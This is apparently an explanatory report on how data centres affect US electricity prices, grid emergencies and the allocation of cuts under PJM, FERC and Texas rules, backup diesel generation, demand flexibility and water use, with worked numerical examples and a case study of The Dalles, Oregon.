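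Most of a utility's costs are fixed, which explains how this can happen. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each has to cover 10 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the fixed costs, the average drops to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about 10.8. With *F* for fixed costs and *Q* for sales, the average falls only when

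ΔF ÷ ΔQ < F ÷ Q

so the new customer must cost less per kilowatt-hour to serve than the existing customers do. That is likely when the grid has room to spare, and unlikely when every new customer needs a new line and a new power plant.

The data centre must also cover the costs it adds. If it adds $100 million of costs but has negotiated a rate of 4 cents, it pays only $80 million, and the other customers' average rises to 10.2 cents even though the average over all sales has fallen. An average can also fall without anybody's price changing. If households in a state pay 16 cents and a data centre pays 7, the state's average falls as the data centre grows. Some of the Berkeley result may come from this effect, so the result is better evidence that load growth doesn't have to raise prices than that households gained from the growth.

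The Berkeley data also end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Until then the region had plenty of spare plants, and an extra customer mostly helped to pay for them. The fixed-cost argument also applies differently in a capacity auction, because every buyer pays the price of the last plant accepted rather than the average cost of all the plants. So the same data centre could have lowered a household's bill in 2022 and raised it in 2026.

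Virginia's legislative auditors reported in December 2024 that data centres were covering their costs under the rates then in force. They also estimated that future data centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month by 2040 to the bill of a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility.

### Special rates for large loads

Many states now put data centres in a separate rate class, with terms that ordinary customers don't face. The usual terms are a long contract, a minimum payment, an exit fee and collateral, meaning cash or a guarantee that the utility can claim if the company fails. In July 2025 Ohio approved such a rate for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Virginia approved a similar class for Dominion's largest customers, starting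 in 2027, with 14-year contracts.

Under an 85 per cent minimum, the company that shrank from 300 megawatts to 100 would still pay for 255, or $20.4 million a year. The loss to other customers would fall from $16 million to $3.6 million. This protection ends with the contract, but a substation can last 40 years.

AEP Ohio's list of data-centre projects fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 once Ohio's rate required applicants to commit money. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real ones that went to a cheaper state, but most were probably duplicates or speculation. Removing them helps households because demand forecasts feed into the capacity auctions.

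Special rates can do little about the auction price. A data centre in Ohio can pay for every wire and transformer that serves it and still raise the price of capacity in New Jersey. Indiana has gone further by separating the power plants that supply large loads. In November 2026 FERC approved contracts for an affiliate of the utility NIPSCO to supply these loads, which is meant to shield the utility's other customers, according to Troutman Energy Report.

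### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026 the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment by large electricity users to pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. A voluntary pledge is easier to get than rules from 13 state commissions, and data-centre companies have good reason to want less local opposition, but households can't enforce the pledge if their bills go up.

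The wording of the promise also matters. In the invented auction, the data centres paid the full price of their capacity, $1.25 million a day, and could fairly say that they had paid for what they used, but other customers still paid $15 million a day more. The promise protects those customers only if the companies pay for new plants early enough to keep the auction price from jumping. When a company buys the output of a plant that already runs, as Amazon did at Susquehanna, everyone else has to replace that output.

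So far the pledge has mostly been cited to support policy positions. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) cited it in support of making large users pay for PJM's emergency capacity purchase. The department wants large loads to be able to "build, bring, or buy" what they need, but the option to buy leaves open whether they would add new supply.

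### PJM's backstop auction

The emergency purchase, which PJM calls the Reliability Backstop Procurement, is an attempt to pay for new plants without paying existing ones more. PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years for new capacity, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. That limit is almost exactly the price in PJM's simulation of the July auction without a price cap. Paying $555 for the missing 6,831 megawatts alone would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Letting the price rise to that level for every plant would have cost another $13.3 billion.

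The drawback is that investors learn to wait for a better offer. If a new plant can get 15 years at $555 from a special purchase, its owner has little reason to accept one year at $325 in the ordinary auction. Hoos, an observer quoted by Utility Dive, thought the market was heading for an "intervention doom loop".

PJM has revised the size of the purchase several times. In April 2026 it aimed for about 14,900 megawatts. In July, the board's decision, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), tied the amount to the shortfall in that month's auction, less any new capacity that large loads arranged for themselves. That put the starting figure at 6,831 megawatts.

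On 29 September, the day before PJM had meant to open bidding, FERC accepted PJM's plan but suspended it for five months. It ordered a hearing on how to divide the cost, what a utility still owes if it leaves PJM, and how much collateral the companies that supply retail customers must post. It also encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better proposal. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reported that cost allocation was FERC's main concern.

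PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) sets out the version of 29 October. Each zone's share of the cost would depend on how much its large loads grow between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 year. For example, a zone with a fifth of the region's peak demand but all of the region's new data centres would pay 20 per cent if PJM divided the cost by peak demand. Under the proposed rule, it would pay the full cost, and customers in other zones would pay nothing.

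The new rule is fairer between zones, but it could leave some households worse off. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explained that PJM bills the companies that supply retail customers, and the states decide how those companies pass the bill on. Households in zones with many data centres would pay a larger share than before unless their state puts the cost on the data centres. PJM has said that the plan's success depends on states doing this, Howland reported. New Jersey has passed a law to start moving such costs and risks onto data centres.

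PJM had also proposed to address the auction problem more directly. From 2029/30, it would have excluded new large loads from the demand it buys capacity for in the ordinary auction until they brought new capacity or received a share of the backstop. In the invented auction, demand would have stayed at 100,000 megawatts and the price at $100, but the data centres would have had no guaranteed capacity. FERC rejected the curtailment plan containing this proposal in October, so the ordinary auction still treats data centre and household demand alike.

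The backstop may be small. If Jefferies is right that PJM needs only 630 megawatts now that utilities have cut their forecasts, it would cost at most about $128 million a year, and who pays for it would matter much less. But the July auction has already set the price for 2028/29 using the older, higher forecast. PJM plans to open bidding for the backstop on 1 March 2027 and to set the final amount on 28 April, if FERC agrees.

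## Who loses power first when electricity runs short?

When a grid runs short of electricity, the first customers to lose power are usually those who have sold the operator the right to cut them off. Homes and small businesses lose power last, in rotating blackouts. Most data centres have no fixed place in this order. In August 2026 PJM proposed putting many new data centres at the front, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October.

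### The usual order

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down, and if they slow too much they disconnect to prevent damage, which can black out a whole region. If the operator can't find more supply, it cuts off some customers to avoid a blackout for all of them.

A grid operator's first defence is its reserves, which are power stations running below full output or able to start within minutes. These cover the sudden loss of a large plant, so the operator tries not to use them up on ordinary demand. As the margin between supply and demand shrinks, it declares an Energy Emergency Alert. At the third and highest level, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026), it may have to cut power to "firm" load, meaning customers who never agreed to interruptions.

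PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a short summary of the August plan, assigns each emergency step to an alert level.

| Alert level | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cut new large loads that lack their own supply (proposed); call the first group of customers paid to reduce demand |
| 2 | Call the remaining paid customers; run power stations at their emergency maximum; accept voluntary cuts, paying only for the energy saved |
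| 2 or 3 | Switch off non-essential equipment in buildings |
| 3 | Run customers' backup generators; lower the voltage slightly; start blackouts |

In practice, the customers who matter most are those PJM pays in advance, through its capacity auctions, to cut their use on request. They had promised to cut about 7.8 gigawatts in the year starting in June 2027, or 4.7 per cent of the forecast peak, according to FERC's *Docket No. ER26-455-000*. Homes and retail services supplied only 3.4 per cent of PJM's demand reduction in the latest estimate, so nearly all of it comes from factories and other large sites.

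An operator can also buy emergency power from its neighbours, but the same weather often affects several grids at once. When PJM used emergency procedures on 12–14 October 2026, temperatures were up to 20 degrees Fahrenheit above normal, and it was also hot in the regions to its west and south. Many power stations and lines are also out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand used to be low. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) quotes Christopher Pilong, who directs PJM's operations planning, comparing data centres' demand to "a rising sea level" that makes this harder because it hardly varies.

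### Who keeps their power in a blackout

A utility carries out a rotating blackout by switching off some of its circuits, the local lines that each serve perhaps a thousand homes and shops. After an hour or so it restores them and switches off others. It normally keeps power on for circuits that serve hospitals, police and fire stations, water and sewage works, and emergency call centres. Everyone else on those circuits also keeps power, so a flat next to a hospital may never lose it. A person who depends on a breathing machine at home usually gets a warning but can still lose power.

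Utilities can rotate outages only while they have enough circuits to switch between. In February 2021, during a severe freeze, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts, and utilities ran out of circuits to swap. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Some of the circuits that utilities cut powered equipment at gas wells and pipelines, so power stations lost fuel and the shortage got worse. Texas has since done more to identify gas equipment that should stay on.

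A large data centre usually connects directly to high-voltage lines rather than to a neighbourhood circuit, so rotating outages can miss it unless the utility has made separate arrangements to cut its power. In that case, a new data centre adds to the shortage but doesn't take a turn losing power. If a utility has to shed 100 megawatts and has 1,000 megawatts of circuits to rotate, each circuit is off a tenth of the time. If a 100-megawatt data centre then arrives without new supply and outside the rotation, the utility has to shed 200 megawatts from the same circuits, and households on them lose power a fifth of the time.

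### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM called its plan the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, or IRAS. "Resource adequacy" is the industry's term for having enough power stations. In an emergency, PJM would cut power to new large loads without their own supply before calling on the customers it pays to use less power.

In its 13 August filing to FERC, PJM (2026) counted a site as new if it had a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and entered service after 1 June 2027. The date determined which sites the rule covered and was not a deadline for finding supply. Extra demand at a smaller site would also count if it pushed the site over 50 megawatts, as when a 45-megawatt site added 10 megawatts. The wording appears to leave out modest growth at sites already above that size, such as a 500-megawatt campus that added 40 megawatts.

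A site could gain an exemption if PJM's emergency purchase of new capacity covered its needs, or if it brought new capacity at least equal to its own peak demand. PJM would count that capacity at its accredited value, roughly the output planners expect from a plant in an emergency. If planners credited a solar farm with a tenth of its maximum output, a 100-megawatt data centre relying on solar alone would need 1,000 megawatts of panels. The owner of the new plant would also have to sell its capacity in a PJM auction before the data centre's exemption began. The plan did not cover areas where utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auctions.

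PJM would have used IRAS only in years when new large loads without supply had left the region short of its reliability target. Even then, it could have ordered cuts only when supply might not cover its reserves or when lines came close to unsafe limits. If the region passed a set test three years in a row, the cut-off date would have moved forward, and older sites would have left the group because they no longer counted as new.

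PJM would tell each utility how many megawatts to shed, because it doesn't control the switches at individual customers. Each utility's cut would be proportional to its share of the new large load without supply. If one utility had 1,500 megawatts of such load and another had 500, PJM would split a 1,000-megawatt cut into 750 and 250. The states and utilities would choose which sites to cut off, and a data centre with its own generators could keep running on them.

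To make this possible, PJM proposed a register of all large loads, old and new. It would record each site's size, location and starting date, along with any backup generation and its fuel. States, utilities and regulators could see the information, subject to confidentiality rules. Without the register, PJM would have trouble telling how much of a zone's demand came from sites that had not brought their own power supply.

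The plan also offered credit to large loads when PJM cut their power, and states and utilities would decide how to share the cost among customers in the affected area. Households might therefore have paid a data centre to use less power during a shortage it had helped to cause. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, noted that data centres could waive the payment to keep to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. There is still a case for payment, because a company told to stop work for the benefit of others loses something, and customers later in the order are paid for the same sacrifice. A high payment would, however, weaken the incentive to bring new supply, which was the plan's main purpose.

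### A shortage of 3 gigawatts

Suppose a region is 3 gigawatts short on a hot evening. Every power station is running and neighbouring regions have no power to sell. New large loads without their own supply are drawing 2 gigawatts. Customers who are paid to reduce their demand can cut 7.8 gigawatts, the same amount as in PJM. In a second version, those customers have already been cutting back for hours and can cut only 1 gigawatt more.

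The table shows who gives up power under the old order, under PJM's plan, and under a third order in which customers paid to cut their use go first and the new sites go second.

| Paid reduction still available | Old order | PJM's plan | Paid customers first, then new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 GW | Paid customers 3 GW | New sites 2 GW, paid customers 1 GW | Paid customers 3 GW |
| 1 GW | Paid customers 1 GW, blackouts 2 GW | New sites 2 GW, paid customers 1 GW | Paid customers 1 GW, new sites 2 GW |

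With 7.8 gigawatts available, no household loses power under any of the three orders. PJM's plan mainly helps the factories and other businesses that PJM pays, because it asks them to cut 1 gigawatt instead of 3 for the same advance payment. On the second evening, the old order causes blackouts totaling 2 gigawatts, about as much as a million homes use at 2 kilowatts each. The other two orders avoid these blackouts.

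Cutting power to data centres before resorting to blackouts protects households, but cutting it before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their use adds little for households on the evening itself. PJM still had one good reason to cut data centres first. Paid customers tire of interruptions, and a region that calls on them every week will probably have fewer of them the next year. A plan to cut new data centres after the paid customers but before blackouts would have been easier to defend as a last protection for homes, though it might not have solved the legal problems.

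### Why FERC rejected it

According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC found that each rejected part, including the rules for bringing new capacity, either appeared to lie outside FERC's authority or had not been shown by PJM to be reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. A different version of the parts rejected for lack of proof might do better. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote separately.

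PJM had expected both objections. On jurisdiction, it argued that the plan respected the usual division between federal and state regulators, because PJM would set the number of megawatts and the states would decide which customers to cut and how to share the costs. One weakness in this argument is that PJM's number depended on what kind of retail customers a utility served and whether those customers had brought supply. States could still choose which sites to cut, but they could not easily treat new data centres like other customers.

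On discrimination, PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class with no real equivalent among existing customers. This is persuasive when comparing a gigawatt campus with a house, but much less so when comparing two identical data centres that opened on either side of the cut-off date.

PJM also compared its plan with the conditional service at SPP, the Great Plains operator. SPP's service likely differs in that customers request it so they can connect before their permanent supply is ready. Customers also choose whether to take the non-firm services that FERC ordered for co-located loads. PJM's plan, by contrast, would have changed the terms for every large site that opened after a certain date. PJM could fairly reply that its customers also had a choice, since they could bring their own supply, but new plants in the region take years to build, so they may have had little choice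 in practice.

FERC let the 50-megawatt definition and the register stand. PJM had agreed in its filing that FERC could rule on the parts of its plan separately, and PJM's members had overwhelmingly supported the register. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, described the rejected parts as the most controversial.

The principle behind the plan had support outside PJM. Scott Corwin, head of the American Public Power Association, said in July that other customers "should not bear the brunt of the costs of serving data centers."

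According to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, the rejection leaves the matter largely to the states. They can use the register to write their own rules, but a shortage in PJM is usually regional. If Ohio cuts power to its data centres first and Virginia doesn't, Ohio's cuts help keep the power on in Virginia too, so each state has some reason to wait for the others.

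PJM has since turned to softer measures. Pilong told FERC on 21 October that PJM was working on interim service for large loads that accept interruptions. He said PJM needed data centres to follow its instructions as reliably as power stations do. State ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor have asked PJM to delay the December auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argue that going ahead threatens reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

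### Texas

Texas settled much of the same question with Senate Bill 6, a law passed in 2025. Most of the state's grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the law didn't have to fit into a division between state and federal powers.

The law generally applies to sites of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during a blackout order, which addresses the problem of large customers that are outside the blackout rotation. In an emergency, ERCOT can also require large sites with enough backup generation to use it or to reduce their demand. It must give reasonable notice, and it first calls on the services it buys in the market. Critical users, such as essential gas facilities, are exempt.

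The Texas rule is close to the third order in the invented shortage, in which customers paid to cut their use lose power first, then large sites, then households. It also differs from PJM's plan because a Texas data centre can't avoid the rule by bringing a new power station. This makes the rule simpler and fairer between data centres, but gives them less reason to add supply.

Texas law treats co-location more strictly. A large load needs approval from the state's Public Utility Commission to draw directly from an existing power station. The commission can attach conditions, such as requiring the load to cut its use when the grid is short so that the plant's output goes to everyone else. Most of the argument in PJM's Susquehanna case was about charges, while the Texas approach addresses the hours when the lost output would hurt most.

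### Emergency orders for backup generators

Data centres have backup generators, mostly diesel, that could supply a lot of power but normally sit idle during a shortage. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order generators to run in an emergency, and in 2026 the Department of Energy used it several times to make these backup generators available to the grid operator PJM.

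The first order, described in DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), ran from 26 to 31 January. It let PJM direct data centres and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert.

PJM asked for another emergency order on 17 May. Its application, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), cited unusually hot weather for the season. DOE's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026), which announced the order for 18 to 20 May, also mentioned the number of plants and lines out for maintenance. PJM applied again on 27 June, according to DOE's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). On 30 June, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an order for the early-July heat wave, when PJM's demand threatened to set a record.

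These orders authorised PJM to call on the generators, but they do not show that it did. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that backup generators did run in Florida during exceptional cold in February, when DOE issued three emergency orders there. Under IRAS, a new data centre might have switched to diesel at alert level 1, before a factory took its paid cut, whereas the DOE orders for PJM place data centres' generators after the paid cuts and just before blackouts.

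Pollution is a reason to keep diesel near the end of the sequence. The federal limit for the large standby generators that many data centres own is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel per kilowatt-hour. A modern gas-fired power station with pollution controls emits perhaps 0.05 grams of nitrogen oxides. Running 1,000 megawatts of standby diesel for six hours at the limit would emit about 38 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel, plus up to 1.2 tonnes of soot. The gas plant would emit about 0.3 tonnes of nitrogen oxides for the same output. Nitrogen oxides form ozone in hot sunshine, so the diesel pollution would come on the days when the air is already worst, and in northern Virginia much of it would come from sites close to homes.

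The generators' actual emissions could be lower, since newer ones have better controls and many run below the limit. A few hours of diesel use is also probably less harmful than a blackout in a heat wave, when people lose their air conditioning and some run small petrol generators. Routine use would be harder to justify. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down an environmental rule that let emergency diesel generators run for up to 100 hours a year in paid demand-reduction programmes. An emergency order can override such restrictions for a few days, but a region that expects shortages every summer needs a longer-term solution.

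### Can data centres cut their demand on request?

The largest recent test of whether data centres can leave the grid quickly was unplanned. On 22 July 2026, about 3,900 megawatts of large loads in PJM switched to backup generation without being asked, in response to routine disturbances on the transmission lines. A similar event in northern Virginia in July 2024 involved about 1,500 megawatts.

The July 2026 drop in demand was larger than the hypothetical 3-gigawatt shortage and half the size of PJM's pool of paid reductions, so data centres can physically cut enough demand to cover such a shortage. But the drop came when the grid didn't need it, and it caused worrying swings in voltage that PJM and the transmission owners had to manage. PJM now wants "ride-through" rules that would require data centres to stay connected through minor disturbances, because disconnecting on their own at the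 wrong time makes the grid less reliable. The same cut would be valuable if it came on an operator's signal.

A data centre can also cut its demand without generators by doing less computing. Operators can pause model training because the software regularly saves its progress. Users' questions need prompt answers, but a company can sometimes respond slightly more slowly or send the work to another region.

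In May 2025, the software company Emerald AI worked with the local utility and several partners in Phoenix to test whether a data centre could reduce its power use when electricity demand was high. The test used 256 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at an Oracle data centre. The testers labelled each job by how much slowing it could tolerate, from none to roughly half. During a period of high demand, the software slowed or paused the tolerant jobs and cut the cluster's power use by 25 per cent for three hours without exceeding those limits.

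The result is encouraging but small. With their servers, 256 such processors use roughly a quarter of a megawatt, so the cut was around 60 kilowatts, which is what about 30 homes use at the busiest hour. The testers also chose the mix of jobs. A data centre that rents its computers to hundreds of customers may not know which jobs can wait, and it may have promised in its contracts not to delay any. Emerald AI and PJM are now studying the method at several data centres in the region, including one that the chip maker Nvidia runs in Manassas, Virginia.

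Google said in 2025 that it had reduced the power it used for machine learning during three grid events the year before, working with the public utility in Omaha. It then signed agreements for similar cuts with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Bitcoin miners have cut the most, because no customer is waiting for their work. In August 2023, the Texas miner Riot Platforms received $31.7 million in credits for cutting its use and selling back power it had already bought, over three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month.

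Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25 per cent of the electricity they could use in a year. That equals about 22 hours at full power, although in practice the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. The estimate covers generating capacity but leaves out many local limits on what the wires can carry, so it is more useful for showing that the cuts could be short than for deciding where a data centre can connect.

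Even brief cuts are expensive for the company. If the building and its computers cost $40 million per megawatt and last five years, each megawatt costs about $900 for every hour it stands idle. That is much less than the damage from a blackout, which planners often put at several thousand dollars a megawatt-hour or more, but much more than the cost of diesel. A generator burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, which costs $280 at $4 a gallon. A company that can either idle its computers or run generators will therefore usually run the generators. A rule that cuts power to data centres first will also expose their neighbours to exhaust, unless it specifies which kind of reduction counts.

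## Do data centres take water that people need?

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove day and night. Evaporating water does this cheaply and uses less power than the alternatives. American data centres evaporate a small share of the country's water, but most of them buy it from the utilities that supply homes, and they use the most in the hottest weeks of summer.

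### How cooling uses water

In an evaporative system, warm water from the building falls through a cooling tower while fans draw air upward. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest returns to the building cooler. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and adds fresh water.

A closed loop recirculates the same liquid, like a car's cooling system. A building can have closed loops indoors and still evaporate water in a tower on the roof (Masanet 2026, *Estimating data center water use*), though developers often promise "closed-loop cooling" as if it meant using no water. A dry cooler instead blows outdoor air over the pipes and evaporates nothing. With dry coolers, a site with 100 megawatts of computers needs perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 million litres to fill its main cooling loop, about what three to eight American homes use indoors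 in a year, and little after that.

Water withdrawn is everything a user takes from a river, aquifer or reservoir. Water consumed is the part that doesn't come back, usually because it evaporates. A shower consumes very little of the water it withdraws, because most of it drains to a treatment works and then to a river. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres evaporate about 75 per cent of the water they take, compared with about 12 per cent for other users of public water.

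### The most a site could evaporate

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so

3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour

A site that gives off 100 megawatts of heat produces 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, it would use 3.6 million litres of water a day.

The average American home uses 522 litres of water a day indoors, so the site, which consumes 3.6 million litres a day, seems to match about 6,900 homes. Masanet warns against this comparison because it compares water the data centre consumes with water that mostly passes through a house. If the site consumes 75 per cent of the water it takes, it takes 4.8 million litres a day, as much as 9,200 homes. If homes consume 12 per cent of the water they take, the site consumes as much as 57,000 homes. The 9,200 figure reflects the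 demand on the utility's pipes and pumps, and the 57,000 figure reflects the water lost to a river downstream.

Real sites usually use much less water than the theoretical figure. In cool weather, outdoor air can do much of the cooling, and many sites run their cooling towers only when it gets hot. Some use dry coolers all year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023 and used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is under 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, a quarter of the theoretical figure.

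### Why the estimates differ so much

The same laboratory's figures show on-site use tripling between 2014 and 2023. Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data*, a University of Colorado report on state water laws, cites the laboratory's projection of about 124 billion litres in 2028. Han and colleagues expect 227 to 416 billion litres in 2030. They started from the 2024 sustainability reports of 12 large operators and assumed that water use per unit of computing would stay the same. If it fell by 10 per cent a year, their totals would drop by about half. Their original range is only 4 to 7 per cent of what American public water systems consume.

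Water used to generate electricity is probably a larger amount, but much harder to estimate. Many power stations also cool themselves by evaporation. The standard calculation multiplies the electricity used by the computers by the water that each kilowatt-hour needs:

W = IT × (WUE + PUE × EWIF)

IT is the computers' electricity use, WUE is the water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, PUE is the site's total electricity use divided by IT, and EWIF is the water power stations consume per kilowatt-hour. Masanet put the lowest and highest values that studies give for the United States in 2030 into this formula.

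| Assumption for 2030 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' electricity use (billion kWh) | 295 | 612 |
| Water on site (litres per kWh of computing) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Total electricity per kWh of computing | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Water at power stations (litres per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Total water consumed (billion litres) | 405 | 9,670 |

The results differ by a factor of 24, and the high one is hard to believe. A data centre that uses 1.75 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour that reaches its computers could evaporate at most about 2.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour reaching them. A national average of 2.5 litres would therefore mean that almost every data centre in the country cools by evaporation all year. The figure of 7.6 litres at power stations appears to be based on data from the late 1990s.

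Hydroelectric dams cause much of the disagreement about how much water power stations consume. Water evaporates from their reservoirs, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. If they attribute all of it, American hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. If they subtract what evaporated before the dams existed and divide the rest between electricity and the reservoirs' other uses, such as irrigation and flood control, the figure falls to about 4.

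The Berkeley researchers estimated that power stations used about 800 billion litres of water to supply American data centres in 2023, 12 times what the data centres used directly. But the International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that all the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including water for power generation and chip manufacture. American data centres can't account for more water than all the world's data centres, so the two estimates must count water differently, most likely in how they treat hydropower. The agency expected the global total to reach about 1,200 billion litres in 2030.

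James (2026), in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*, reported an estimate that cooling accounts for only about 4 per cent of AI's water footprint, with power generation and chip factories making up the rest. That is a reason to worry less about cooling in general, but not in a town whose own wells and pipes supply the water.

### A small share of the year and a large share of the hottest day

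Public water systems, like electricity grids, have to meet the highest demand of the year. Treatment works, pumps and pipes each have a daily limit, and storage tanks help only for a short time. Han and colleagues found that a data centre often uses six times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, and sometimes more than ten times as much, because evaporative cooling may run for only a few weeks a year.

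A hypothetical town can deliver 10 million litres of water a day. It uses 6 million on an average day and 9 million on the hottest. A new data centre will use 100 million litres a year, or about 274,000 a day. That is less than 5 per cent of the town's current use, which looks harmless in an annual report. But if the data centre needs six times its average on the hottest day, it takes 1.6 million litres, and total demand reaches 10.6 million. The town must then restrict somebody's use or build extra capacity that it needs only a few days a year.

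Some places have little spare water supply. A data centre in Newton County, Georgia, asked for 23 million litres a day, which could have exhausted the county's spare supply. In Wisconsin, a developer requested 4.5 million litres a day from a town with less than 7.6 million to spare, and paid more than $100 million for upgrades. An Indiana district is building new supply for a data centre that may not get its full 30 million litres a day until 2031. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new capacity by 2030 if their water intensity doesn't improve. For comparison, New York City supplies about 3.8 billion litres on an average day.

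Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, where demand is already large compared with supply. James gives the same fraction for 809 planned sites in drought areas. Neither figure shows that a particular utility is short of water, since a desert city may have plenty in storage and a rainy town may have an old, undersized treatment works.

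### Who has the right to the water

In most of the western United States, the first person to put water from a river to use has the first claim on it, a rule called prior appropriation. Suppose a river normally provides 100 units a day, and a farm has had the right to 50 since 1890, a city to 40 since 1920, and a data centre to 20 since 2025. In a normal year the data centre gets only 10. If drought cuts the river to 70, the farm still gets 50, the city gets 20 and the data centre gets nothing.

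The rule protects whoever holds the older right, but rights can be sold. If the data centre bought the farm's 1890 right, it would get its water before the city did, though most states would let it take only what the farm had consumed. Some western states rank household use above other uses in a shortage, but a city that relies on this often has to compensate the holder of the older right.

Eastern states mostly began with riparian rights, under which anyone who owns land along a river may make reasonable use of its water and neighbours share any shortage. Many of these states now also require permits for large withdrawals. Groundwater rules vary more. Texas lets landowners pump fairly freely even if a neighbour's well runs dry, although local districts can set limits. Arizona regulates pumping around its main cities.

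These rules apply to most data centres only indirectly. The Water Foundation estimates that municipal systems supply 97 per cent of data centres' water. The city holds the water right, and the data centre is a customer with a contract. A data centre that opened last year can therefore benefit from a right the city has held since 1920 as fully as a long-established household can.

Idaho's 2026 law declares that data centres' water use conflicts with the local public interest, which the state must consider when a data centre applies for new water rights or to transfer existing ones. Data centres that start construction from July 2026 may consume water for cooling only if a municipal or district system supplies it. The law protects farmers and rivers from data centres that would draw water under their own rights, but it steers them towards the systems that serve homes. Anderson and Stellato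 note that other western states could copy the law, but that data centres' use of municipal water may limit its effect.

### Where a data centre ranks in a drought

A city's drought plan usually determines who has to cut back, however courts might eventually rule on a human right to water. Most American plans treat a data centre as a commercial or industrial customer. They generally restrict lawn watering, car washing and fountains first, then require percentage cuts from businesses, and protect water for drinking, sanitation and hospitals throughout. In the most severe stage, homes therefore have priority over data centres, as they do over factories.

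The early stages of drought restrictions can favour data centres over households. During Virginia's drought in June 2026, Heckt (2026), in *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions*, reported that data centres were subject to the same rules as every other customer. But when restrictions start with lawn watering, households lose a use that matters to them, while a cooling tower can usually keep running because it counts as part of a business's operations. Losing a lawn is much less serious than losing drinking water, and few data centres have had to give up water so that a town could keep drinking, so this is mainly a question of fairness.

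A Tennessee bill, still pending in June 2026, would have a state board presume that homes and public needs come before industrial uses of water when it decides whether to permit a data centre. The presumption wouldn't settle which uses come first once the site is running.

### The Dalles, Oregon

Google opened its first data centre in The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River, in 2006. Ehrlich's investigation for Oregon Public Broadcasting, *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026), found that Google's share of the city's water rose from 12 per cent in 2012 to about a third in 2024. Anderson and Stellato put the share at nearly 40 per cent in 2025, when Google used roughly 2.1 billion litres.

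In 2021 Google agreed to provide $28.5 million of water infrastructure, and the city guaranteed it a certain amount of water each year for two new buildings. Google also gave the city some of the groundwater rights of an aluminium smelter whose site it had bought. Google says the underground storage system it transferred provides over 380 million extra litres a year. That is less than a third of the growth in Google's own use between 2012 and 2024.

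A newspaper asked for Google's water records in 2021. The district attorney agreed that they were public, but the city of The Dalles sued to stop their release. The city settled a year later and now publishes the figures routinely, according to Uplift Local's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute*.

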